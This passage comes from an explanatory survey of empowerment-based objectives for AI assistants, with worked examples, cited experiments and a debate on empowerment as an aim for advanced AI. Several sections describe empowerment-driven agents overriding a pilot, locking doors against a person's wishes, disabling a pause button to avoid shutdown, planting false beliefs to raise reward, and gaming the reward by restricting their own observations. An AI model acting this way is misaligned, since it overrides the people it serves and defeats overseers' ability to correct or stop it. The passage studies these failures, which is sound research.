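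The bonus rewards the copilot for keeping the lander controllable, regardless of who controls it. If the copilot ignored every command and flew the lander itself, the pilot's own empowerment would be zero, but the bonus would be as large as with the pilot in full control, provided the craft stayed steady and high above the ground. A controllable lander benefits the pilot only if the copilot also lets the pilot's commands through. In this study, that depended mainly on a separate rule that the copilot should step in only when a command looked clearly worse than the best alternative.

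To measure the pilot's own empowerment, a simulation would have to vary the pilot's commands and include how the copilot responds to them. Researchers could also ask pilots to head for different sites with the same copilot and check how closely the lander's path followed their choices. The user study had no condition in which people flew alone, so it shows that the bonus made a copilot more useful, but not how much control people gained or lost by having one.

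Reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Du and colleagues' paper, accepted it but listed its simplistic test environments among the limitations. When Du and colleagues made the coefficient too large in the same simple game, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. This failure may be the most informative result for the question of control.

This is because the bonus favors staying in the air, where a lander can reach many positions within the next few seconds. Once it has touched down, it can reach hardly any, and the game is over. Suppose a landing earns 100 points and each step in the air earns a bonus of 0.2. A copilot that hovers through a game of 1,000 steps collects 200 points, twice what it would get for landing, if we ignore discounting and the penalty for running out of time. With a bonus of 0.02 per step, hovering earns only 20 points, so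 landing is better.

An empowerment-driven agent stays at the edge of a cliff, where it could jump but never does, because it prefers to keep its options open. The same preference makes the copilot hover. The agent at the cliff gives up only its own jump, whereas the copilot keeps the lander's options open by preventing the pilot from taking the one the pilot wants.

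## Learned estimates of a partner's empowerment, from simulated helpers to language-model assistants

The lander copilot's bonus was calculated from ten random simulated runs at each state, which required a simulator that could restart the game from any position. Assistants outside games rarely have one. Calculating empowerment exactly is harder still. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that a program needs a model of how actions lead to outcomes, has to find the mix of actions that gives the most control, and must repeat this for every state it might move to. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can do this on a small grid, but not when each state is an image or a page of text.

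Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, point out that a program can't work out another agent's empowerment just by watching it move from state to state, because it would have to try out that agent's actions in a simulator. Researchers have therefore turned to quantities that a program can learn from recorded behaviour. Like effective empowerment, most of these depend on what the partner usually does rather than on everything it could do.

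### Rewarding a helper for another agent's choices

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper to increase the choices of another agent, the leader, without telling the helper what the leader wanted. They defined choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader can be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals entropic choice over one step if each action leads with certainty to a different state.

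All three assume that the leader follows its usual policy. At the four-door junction, if P picks each door equally often, its discrete choice is 4 and both entropies are 2 bits. If P always takes the first door, its discrete choice falls to 1 and both entropies fall to zero, although the other doors are still open.

Entropic choice matches effective empowerment when outcomes are certain, but it does not subtract noise. On the slippery floor, P still ends up in each room a quarter of the time, so P's entropic choice stays at 2 bits while its empowerment drops to about 0.8 bits. A could also raise P's entropic choice by carrying P to random rooms. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevented this by measuring the entropy that remains for an observer who knows A's actions, which is zero if A does the carrying. This excludes variety caused by A but still counts variety caused by chance.

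The first tests of the helper used a small grid. In one layout, the leader's apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to hold the door open if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to future rewards. In the other layout, the apple was in a dead end that the leader could reach alone. With a short horizon and a high weight on future rewards, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a leader in a dead end has few choices. With a long horizon, it stayed out of the way. A helper using Assistance via Empowerment, the method of Du and colleagues, opened the door at only one of the three horizons tested and blocked the dead end at two. When the helper's reward was the apple itself, the leader always reached it.

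In two larger tasks, the researchers used immediate choice because it needs much less computation. In a foraging game, the leader could collect an apple only if the helper stood on another side of it at the same time. Over five training runs, helpers rewarded for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as helpers rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from pursuers that had learned to hunt as a team. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were rewarded for the leader's immediate choice than when they received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. If so, immediate choice was easier to learn from but not necessarily a better goal.

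Immediate choice suits tag, where a cornered leader has only one way to run, but it could mislead in other tasks. A leader that picks four moves equally often has 2 bits of immediate choice. If one move is clearly best and the leader takes it 97 percent of the time, and each of the others 1 percent, it has only 0.24 bits. An agent right next to what it wants would therefore score badly. All the leaders were also programs with fixed policies. In the two larger tasks, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from those policies, but a helper for people would have to estimate it.

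### Comparing two predictions of the future

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers and colleagues, describes a method that brings the partner's actions back in. They call it Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. It rewards the assistant A by comparing two predictions of a state g that P reaches some random number of steps later:

r = log [ p(g | state, A's action, P's action) / p(g | state, A's action) ]

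This reward resembles the influence bonus of Wang and colleagues, but it compares predictions with and without P's action rather than A's behaviour. Suppose P is equally likely to choose any of the four doors and walks through the first. An observer who knows P's action is certain that P will end up in the first room, while one who doesn't gives it a 25 percent chance, so A earns log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If A carries P to the first room, both observers are certain of the outcome and A earns nothing.

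Predicting the probability of every possible later state would be too hard in a complex task. ESR learns the ratio indirectly:

1. The program records states, both agents' actions and the states that followed a random number of steps later.
2. Three neural networks turn these records into lists of numbers. The first, φ, encodes the current state with both actions. The second, φ′, encodes the state with only A's action, and the third, ψ, encodes the later state.
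3. The program trains the networks on a matching task. Given one moment, they have to pick out the state that really followed from a batch of states that followed other moments.
4. After training, the product of φ and ψ shows how much likelier the later state is after both actions than it is in general. The product of φ′ and ψ does the same with P's action left out. Subtracting one from the other cancels the general likelihood and leaves the log ratio that A needs, apart from a constant that does not affect what A learns.

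A then learns from this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the program keeps collecting experience and updating the networks. Because A's rewards add up over time, A can benefit from a step now that gives P more influence later.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and what the human gains:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is the effective empowerment, summed over the interaction. J is the human's average reward over all the goals they might have, e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and β describes how strongly the human favours better actions over worse ones. Rearranging the formula shows that J is at least (e/β)√E, so quadrupling E doubles this lower bound.

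The proof assumes that the human chooses better actions more often, following a Boltzmann distribution, and that their possible goals are spread evenly, so no state is more likely to matter than any other. It also assumes that the human can reach every state given unlimited time and that the horizon is long enough.

Real goals are not spread evenly. For example, someone in a hallway usually cares about only one or two of the places they could go. The theorem also concerns the average reward over goals, so a person with one particular goal can get less reward while the average rises. The theorem sets only a minimum for that average, so the average could also fall as empowerment rises, as long as it stays above the minimum.

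### Blocks and onions

ESR, a newer method, did better than Assistance via Empowerment on the harder block-pushing grids. Myers and colleagues tested grids with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks, again with a simulated person. ESR took longer to learn with two blocks, but with more blocks Assistance via Empowerment failed, as did goal inference and a method that infers the person's reward.

The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together in a cramped kitchen. The partner was a program trained to imitate recorded play (behavioural cloning). The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

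| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Assistance via Empowerment | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in every kitchen, but it beat random actions by only 21 to 40 percent, a smaller gain than its lead over the other methods suggests. In the Cramped Room, both other methods scored well below random, probably because they got in the cook's way. The comparison did not include an assistant trained on the game's true score, so it does not show how much help was possible.

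In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, one pot was nearly full and another was empty. The ESR assistant waited until the simulated cook put an onion in the empty pot, then added one there too. Filling the nearly full pot might have finished a dish sooner, but adding to the cook's pot gave the cook's action a larger effect, which the reward encouraged.

Myers and colleagues did not test ESR with real people. The assistant has to see everything the person does, and it learns by trial and error alongside them, which would frustrate most users. They also warn that the method assumes both agents observe the same state, and that an assistant that could restrict its own observations might collect the reward without helping.

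### Finishing only what is obvious

Working with text avoids some of these problems, because a writer's actions are the words themselves and many are already recorded. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis and colleagues (2025) used existing text to train coding assistants that suggest how a program continues. Their method, Empower, doesn't need live users or ratings.

The method picks a point in a finished piece of text. A pre-trained language model then estimates how predictable the text after that point is, given only the text before it. The method keeps the later text until its unpredictability passes a threshold, and the assistant learns to write this predictable part and then stop.

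Suppose a programmer is typing the first line of a loop. If the model assigns the rest of that line a probability of 95 percent, its unpredictability is −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. The next line could do many things, and the model assigns a probability of 10 percent to the one the programmer writes, so its unpredictability is about 3.3 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, the assistant learns to finish the first line and leave the second to the programmer.

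Unpredictability sets an upper limit on effective empowerment, so an assistant that writes only predictable text takes over actions through which the programmer would have had little influence anyway. But an unpredictable action can also have little influence. If a programmer is equally likely to name a variable "total" or "sum", the choice carries 1 bit of information, yet the program runs the same either way. Empower doesn't distinguish such a choice from one that decides how the program works. It also evaluates one stretch of text at a time and doesn't calculate how a suggestion changes what the programmer can do later.

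Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a simulated programmer, the language model Gemma-3-27B, on 554 competitive programming problems. The assistants were three smaller models. In each of up to 50 rounds, Gemma accepted or rejected a suggestion and added up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) of its own. Empower raised the rate of correct programs by an average of 192 percent over a baseline trained on the same text without the stopping rule. It also came first on a score that counts a correct program for less the more the programmer had to read and write:

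score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A correct program that took 1,000 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores 0.82, and an incorrect one scores zero.

These assistants were also trained on text from Gemma, its attempted solutions to 4,138 problems, so they learned to anticipate the same model they would later help. The baselines trained on that text had the same advantage, and Empower also scored higher than the baseline when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer. Still, the 192 percent figure comes from models helping models. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits it and reports only results from people.

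### Eighteen programmers

In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the training and could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time.

| Measure | Empower | Comparison assistant |
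|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Share who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as were the differences in acceptance and deletion, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). The value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test on 14 of 18 people. A two-sided test, which also allows for a preference for the other assistant, would give about 0.03.

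Participants turned down more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. They accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer overall, about 17 per person compared with 21 for the comparison assistant (acceptance rate multiplied by number of suggestions). Empower's suggestions were also typically about half as long.

This makes it hard to tell why people liked Empower. They may have liked it because it stopped where they had a real decision to make, as Ellis and colleagues believe, or just because it interrupted them less. Comparing it with an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions at random points would help separate these explanations. After a pilot, the researchers also set the threshold to 4 for this study, up from 0.32 in the simulation, so people used a version that completed text that was much less predictable.

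A preference is also weak evidence about control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language-model assistants can disempower their users, warns that preference data may mainly reflect people's satisfaction in the moment and miss longer-term effects. It recommends building empowerment explicitly into the models that score an assistant's answers during training. The coding study did not measure whether people using Empower felt more in charge of their programs, which is closer to what the objective is meant to increase.

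### From an agent's own empowerment to a user's

Several methods from 2026 can handle much larger tasks, but they measure the agent's own empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) applies the same subtraction of two predictions as ESR to agents that browse websites and use software tools. Its program, EELMA, first converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so two descriptions of the same situation count as nearly the same state even if they use different words.

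In small text games, where the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly, EELMA's estimates followed the true values closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The estimates also tracked reward. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, an agent's reward in a grid game fell, and its empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, agents with higher empowerment earned more reward in three of four areas. Across all four, the correlation between empowerment and reward was a modest 0.39.

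The exceptions explain why it was not higher. In the shopping area, agents navigated the site well enough but struggled to reason about prices. One model went to the real internet in 40 percent of its Reddit tasks, which gave it many new states to reach but did not help with the task. In a customer-service test where nearly every attempt failed, the weakest model had the highest score because it invented invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

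EELMA can also identify moments when an agent gains power. In a version of WebArena where agents had to find a password before they could use an administrator's page, entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored slightly below zero. (True mutual information is never negative, but the approximation can be.) Song and colleagues propose using this to monitor agents, so a high score for an agent's own empowerment may call for closer supervision.

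Ji and colleagues estimate something closer to capacity. Their agent learns many skills, which are different ways of behaving from the same starting point. A classifier predicts from the outcome which skill the agent was using. The more accurately it predicts the skill, the more futures the agent can choose between, and a second policy steers the agent towards states where the skills are easiest to tell apart. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, agents trained this way made tools and built shelters at night, when enemies appear. The researchers counted only changes to the agent's inventory, since the agent might otherwise have learned to control its own health by lowering it.

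Using this method for a partner would mean learning the partner's skills, either by simulating the partner or by asking a person to try many ways of behaving. EELMA would be easier to adapt, because it needs only records of a situation, an action and a later situation. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) also uses stored data, to estimate how much information an agent's skills carry about its later states.

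Estimating a user's empowerment would require records of the user's actions and what happened to the user afterwards. A chat log contains the messages but usually not what the user did with the answers. One person also seldom produces hundreds of comparable sessions, whereas EELMA's tests on games used 800 or more runs. Pooling many users would solve that problem, but the result would describe an average user and could hide a few who had lost control. Pooling would also raise privacy concerns, which Song and colleagues mention even for agents' records. The error messages suggest that a user could also score well with an unhelpful assistant. If the assistant answered every request with a different useless reply, the user's messages would still strongly affect what the user saw next.

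Measuring whether people can get what they want would avoid that result. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham define a person's power by their ability to bring about whatever conditions they might happen to desire. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write a version of this measure as

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, and the sum covers all the candidate goals. An exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable success over a slim chance at many things. At the junction, with the four rooms as goals, P has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, the same as its empowerment. On the slippery floor, P reaches the room it wants 75 percent of the time, and with ζ = 2 its power is log₂(4 × 0.75²), or about 1.2 bits.

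They also derive a check that a company could run on a deployed assistant by comparing how often users achieve their goals with how often the same outcomes would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. If the rates are 70 and 20 percent, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is about 0.84 bits, and the users' empowerment over a session must be at least that high. The check still requires finding out what the users wanted, which assistance through empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

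The two kinds of measure can rank different states highest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues scored randomly generated environments by empowerment, by power and by how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. The scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The simulations covered a single step and had no human participants, so how often the measures would disagree about real users is unknown.

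## How an agent that aims to empower can still restrict or create dependence

When A is rewarded for P's own empowerment, it can sometimes earn more reward by blocking what P wants to do or by making P rely on its help, even though the reward gives it no direct reason to take control away from P. The lander copilot that hovered instead of landing was an early example. Whether A does this depends on which outcomes it counts, how far ahead it looks, and what it assumes about P and about its own presence.

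### Useless options and blocked commitments

Empowerment counts the outcomes a person can bring about and gives each the same weight. Suppose A has time to unlock only one of two corridors for P. One leads to sixteen empty storerooms, and the other leads to a kitchen and a bedroom. The storerooms give P log₂ 16 = 4 bits and the kitchen and bedroom give 1 bit, so A unlocks the storerooms even if P would rather have the kitchen and bedroom.

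A more serious conflict arises when a person wants to give up options. Suppose three of the four rooms at the junction lead back to it, but the fourth locks behind P for good, and P wants to live there. If A leaves every door open, P has 2 bits on its first visit to the junction, moves into the fourth room and has no options after that. If A blocks the fourth door, P has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, on every visit. Over ten visits, P totals about 16 bits with the door blocked, compared with 2 bits with it open.

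A therefore blocks the door if it adds up P's empowerment over time and expects P to go through. If it counted only P's present empowerment, it would leave the door open, because 2 bits is more than 1.6. People also choose things that close off options, such as getting married, taking out a mortgage or training as a surgeon.

### Protection from risk

Suppose the junction has a fifth door that leads to a tower, and all the other rooms are safe to enter and leave. P climbs the tower every day for the view. The fifth door raises P's empowerment from 2 to about 2.3 bits, but on one descent in a hundred, P falls and can never leave its bed again.

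If A plans ten days ahead, the open door gives P an expected total of about 22 bits and a locked door gives 20, so A leaves it open. If A plans a hundred days ahead, the totals are about 147 and 200, so A locks it. Looking further ahead makes A more restrictive here because the longer plan counts more of the days that P might spend in bed. Neither total depends on how much P enjoys the view.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses its own measure of power to calculate a more extreme case. A robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person could otherwise achieve any of 100 goals, and the robot values each step 1 percent less than the one before. It will give the person the pill only if the chance that they take it is below about one in a million per step.

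Few people would object to that decision. But the same reasoning applies to mountaineering or risky surgery, where most people think a competent adult's wish to take the risk should be taken into account.

### Empowerment with and without the helper

A normally treats itself as part of P's surroundings when it calculates P's own empowerment. Suppose P uses a wheelchair in a building with eight rooms, most of them up a few steps. A can either take P to any room P asks for or spend its time building ramps. The ramps would let P reach four rooms alone, and A could not add to that number.

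| What A does | P's empowerment with A present | P's empowerment without A |
|---|---|---|
| Takes P wherever P asks | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Builds ramps | 2 bits | 2 bits |

If A counts only the first column, it chooses to carry P. The reward would stay at 3 bits even if P had once managed four rooms alone and had since lost the strength to do so. Psychologists have studied this kind of decline in care homes.

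Telling A that it will sometimes be away leads it to build the ramps only if it will be away more than half the time. If A is away for a fraction d of the time, carrying gives P an average of 3 − 2d bits, which is more than the 2 bits from the ramps whenever d is below one half. A designer who wanted A to build the ramps even if it will be away less often could reward it for the lower value in the two columns, which is 1 bit for carrying and 2 for ramps.

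However, relying on help is not always a loss. *Who's in Charge?* does not count it as disempowerment when someone forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. If A never broke down and always did as P asked, 3 bits would be better than 2. The case for ramps is that helpers break down, their owners can withdraw them, and whoever controls a helper can threaten to withdraw it, as with the battery charger.

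### Short horizons and wrong models of the person

A helper that plans only a short way ahead can prevent a temporary restriction that would give someone more options later. Suppose a day of training keeps P in one room, with 0 bits of empowerment, but raises its empowerment from 2 to 3 bits on every later day. Over n days, P gets 2n bits without the training and 3(n − 1) with it, so training gives P a higher total only when n is at least 4. An agent with a one-day horizon would keep P from training. The helper that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained made a similar mistake when it blocked the dead end containing the leader's apple.

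A wrong model of the person can also make an act look empowering when it isn't. If A doesn't know that P can't climb stairs, it will clear a staircase that leads to eight rooms before it builds a ramp to two. A calculates that it has given P 3 bits of empowerment, but P has gained nothing. Underestimating P is just as risky. If A believes P can't open doors, it calculates the same empowerment for P whether the doors are locked or not, so it has no reason to leave them unlocked.

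### Changed beliefs and wishes

Channel capacity depends on what P could do, not on what P wants. Suppose A persuades P that two of the four rooms are not worth visiting. P could still go there, so its empowerment stays at 2 bits and A's reward stays the same. The reward alone gives A no reason to do this, but if A also has to keep the rooms clean, talking P out of using them saves work. A could even tell P that the doors were locked without losing reward, if its calculation covered P's possible movements but not P's beliefs about them.

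Effective empowerment does change when P's wishes change, but this can give A a perverse incentive. Effective empowerment is 1.75 bits if P has a favourite door and uses the others less often, and 2 bits if P uses all four equally. A could therefore gain a quarter of a bit by persuading P to have no favourite.

### The debate over empowerment as an aim for advanced AI

Jacob Cannell argues that developers should build advanced AI to maximise the empowerment of others. He relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. Whatever people come to want in the distant future, they will probably want the means to get it. An AI that provided those means would not need a detailed account of human values, which it might get wrong or lock in as they are now.

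He also thinks the change from a selfish AI to an altruistic one could be small. A highly capable AI would need models of itself and of other agents anyway, and would benefit from a way to estimate its own power. Developers could then apply the same method to people.

One critic replies with a thought experiment in which an AI forces a person to sit at a box. The box encrypts everything the person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different future, so the person's channel capacity is enormous, but the person cannot steer towards a good future.

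Cannell acknowledges a similar problem with the basic formula. Some short string of keystrokes would give any of us billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation counts that money as already ours. He suggests counting only outcomes that a real, computationally limited agent could reach. This would probably remove most of the box's score too, since nobody could work out which action leads to which outcome.

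It would not address the critic's other point, that people sometimes want less power. They may want others to have some power, fear that power would corrupt them, or not want so much power that they could destroy the sun with a typing error.

An AI might also empower people by manipulating them. It could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, which seems fine. But it could instead spend Monday brainwashing the person into wanting more power, so that they would gather more resources from Tuesday on. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than humans would do better to produce the wealth itself. This argument rests on efficiency, so it would fail if persuasion took little effort. Cannell himself expects that an AI could easily influence people with well-chosen words and would eventually want to change their minds in other ways, though he thinks such changes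 would probably be in their long-term interest. His reply also leaves people dependent on the AI for their wealth.

Cannell concedes more to two other objections. One is that an agent that cared only about empowerment would never let anyone spend $100 on a good meal if the money could buy more options later. He therefore limits his claim to people's long-term wants and proposes modelling their short-term wants separately, which he considers easier. He also accepts the objection that people might use their new power badly, which could make the future worse than it would be under an AI that fully shared their values.

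The participants still disagree about how far empowerment explains human motivation. Cannell thinks people learn to want social status almost entirely because it is useful. A critic replies that genes partly explain why some people care about status more than others, which suggests an innate drive. If the critic is right, an AI that provided only useful means would miss some of what people value for its own sake.

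Cannell also expects altruistic and selfish AIs alike to begin by acquiring power for themselves, because power is useful for nearly every goal. That would make them hard to tell apart by what they say or do. He argues that people need to be able to correct an AI only if it starts with the wrong goal. But if they can't tell which kind of AI they have, they can't safely give up that ability.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure of long-term human power

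Heitzig and Potham share the hope that an AI could be useful without knowing what people want. They use the goal-based measure of power that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared with empowerment, log₂ X, where X adds up a person's chances V of achieving each possible goal:

X = Σ V(goal)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 and give every goal the same weight. They then combine everyone's power into the robot's reward for that moment:

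reward = −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η

The sum covers all the people affected. The parameter ξ controls how strongly the reward favours those with little power, and η discourages the robot from giving people more power at one time if that leaves them powerless at another. The robot tries to increase the discounted total of these rewards "softly", meaning that it usually picks high-scoring actions but sometimes picks others, because the measure might leave out something important.

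With ξ = 1, the robot can't make up for taking away a person's last choice between two options. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so X is 2 for both and the inner sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum stays above 1 however much power the other gains.

The measure also allows for people's limited ability to choose well. The robot models a person as acting partly from habit and partly by a rule that favours better actions but makes mistakes. A parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the best action. If each of k options achieves a different goal, the best number to offer is about

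k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the person has the most power, about 1.1 bits, when the robot offers about six options. Twenty options give only 0.65 bits, about the same as two, because the person picks the wrong one too often. A robot that maximised channel capacity would instead offer as many options as it could.

Heitzig and Potham tested the method in one small grid world, where a locked door kept a simulated person from most of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, although it did not know which square the person wanted to reach. This shows that the reward can lead a robot to help, but the robot had little opportunity to restrict anyone in this test.

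### Which problems the new measure solves

Of these problems, the measure does the most to address wrong models of the person, because it accounts for mistakes and habits. But the robot must still model those correctly. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model and lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to find such faults.

Useless options remain a problem if the list of goals includes each of the sixteen storerooms separately. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that a list can distort the result when some goals come in more variations than others. It suggests making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list, but the sixteen storerooms would still count as sixteen goals. The paper also considers letting the robot learn which goals a person is likely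 to have. That could give the storerooms less weight, but it would bring back some of the guesswork the method was meant to avoid.

The robot is less likely to obstruct a commitment that it has to carry out on a person's orders. In one model, a person gives an irreversible command and makes a mistake 10 percent of the time. Asking for confirmation once raises the person's discounted chance of getting the right result from about 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once. (In the 2025 paper's calculation, it asks twice.) The robot then obeys, because if it never carried out the person's orders, the person could not achieve the goal. But this model leaves out the robot's concern for the person's later power. With that included, the robot would have the same reason to delay as it had to withhold the coma pill.

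In the wheelchair example, the reward discourages dependence only if the robot expects to be absent some of the time. With ξ and η both set to 1, the robot's reward is −1/8 while it carries P, −1/2 when it is absent, and −1/4 with ramps. It therefore prefers ramps if it expects to be absent more than a third of the time. This is an improvement on simply averaging bits, where the threshold is half the time. But a robot that expects always to be there would still choose to carry P.

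*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* therefore proposes making the robot assume that its probability of breaking down at each step is greater than 1 − γ, where γ is its discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and the breakdown is permanent, a probability of just over 1 percent per step puts about half of the discounted future after the breakdown, which is enough to make the robot build the ramps. Nobody has reported an experiment with this change.

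Without it, dependence could also make the robot harder to switch off. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves its pause button working only if it predicts that the person will press it less than about once in eleven opportunities. This limit is roughly inversely proportional to the value of the help, so if the help were worth 50 bits, the limit would be about once in fifty. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would then lose its help permanently.

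The measure can also reward deception. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75 percent chance of achieving their goal. If only one does, that person has a one-in-three chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a one-in-six chance. Each person therefore has a better chance of success by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses.

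If the robot can choose what each person believes, it gets more reward by convincing each that the other won't cooperate, because both then cooperate. With ζ at 2 and the other two parameters at 1, its reward is about −3.6, compared with −10 if they had correct beliefs and only one cooperated. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour, but they are not sure such manipulation is bad when it increases people's power overall.

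### Disempowerment in conversations with current assistants

Researchers have begun to look for related problems in language-model assistants that people already use. They measure users' judgement and reliance, or how an assistant's answers might affect them, and do not calculate channel capacity.

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. It considers people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a conversation rarely shows what a user believed or did afterwards, the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause one of these effects. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool and did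 not read users' conversations without permission.

Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor, not as disempowerment. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

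In one pattern, users had the assistant write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, choose the emojis, and decide how many hours to wait before sending. They appeared to use the texts almost word for word and returned immediately for the next one. Some users who sent messages the assistant had drafted later regretted it and felt that the words were not theirs.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause of the increase is unclear, though a change in who gave feedback might explain it. The data don't show what has happened with newer models.

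The study defines disempowerment by what happens to people, not by what they are capable of. Under this definition, someone who lets an assistant write a public comment that misrepresents their views is disempowered, even though they could have written their own. Their channel capacity would not fall, so the study's definition covers changes in beliefs and wishes that empowerment can miss. However, the definition can miss a loss of ability if the user's beliefs and actions still fit their values.

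Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested the assistants themselves. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment, and cite Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment as a related idea. Their 3,000 tests are simulated requests that cover six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
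- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

A language model scores each answer by deducting points from ten. In one test, a statistics student wanted help understanding a result but asked not to be told the explanation. An answer that suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions scored ten, while one that gave the explanation outright scored zero.

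Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for agency across 25 models, and more capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. The tests for value manipulation measured whether the assistant respected a user's odd priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, or steered the user towards something more conventional, such as money. The researchers also compared the scores of four different model judges and had 468 people rate some of the answers.

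An assistant can sometimes score higher on the benchmark by denying the user an option. It loses points if it agrees to act as a user's romantic partner, because the researchers think such relationships can lead to overreliance, though they acknowledge that others would disagree. This scoring rule depends on a judgment about when protection should outweigh choice, which is also the question in the tower and coma pill examples.

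In the wheelchair example, P could reach four rooms alone before A began to help and only two afterwards. Neither study could detect this kind of decline in unaided ability. To do so, researchers would need to test what people can do without an assistant, let them use one for some months, and then test them again without it.

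## When one agent's options reduce another's

The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a room whose only exit is a locked door. Any of them can pick up the single key, open the door and leave, but the door lets only one person through before it closes, and nobody left inside can open it again. Cohen also assumes that nobody actually leaves, so each of the ten is free to go, but only as long as the other nine stay.

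If only one of ten people can leave a room, each person can still end up inside or outside when the others do nothing. Each therefore has 1 bit of empowerment, for a total of 10 bits. But the group has only eleven possible outcomes, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, and log₂ 11 is about 3.5 bits. If each person had a separate door, there would be 1,024 outcomes and the full 10 bits. Adding up individual empowerment can therefore overstate the group's empowerment, and adding up individual freedom has the same problem.

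Even the 1 bit depends on the others not trying for the key. If each of the other nine tries for it half the time, and everyone who tries is equally likely to get it, then a person who tries gets out about 20 percent of the time. Their empowerment falls to about 0.11 bits.

Leaving Cohen's room is a rivalrous option, meaning one agent can gain or use it only by reducing another's options. Non-rivalrous options can increase for both agents. For example, a robot that clears a blocked hallway gives a person more places to go and can also use the hallway.

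A and P can become rivals because they control the same thing, like the pilot and copilot of the lander, or because each controls its own state but disturbs the other's, like two cars on a road. The limits are different in these two cases.

### Two agents controlling one state

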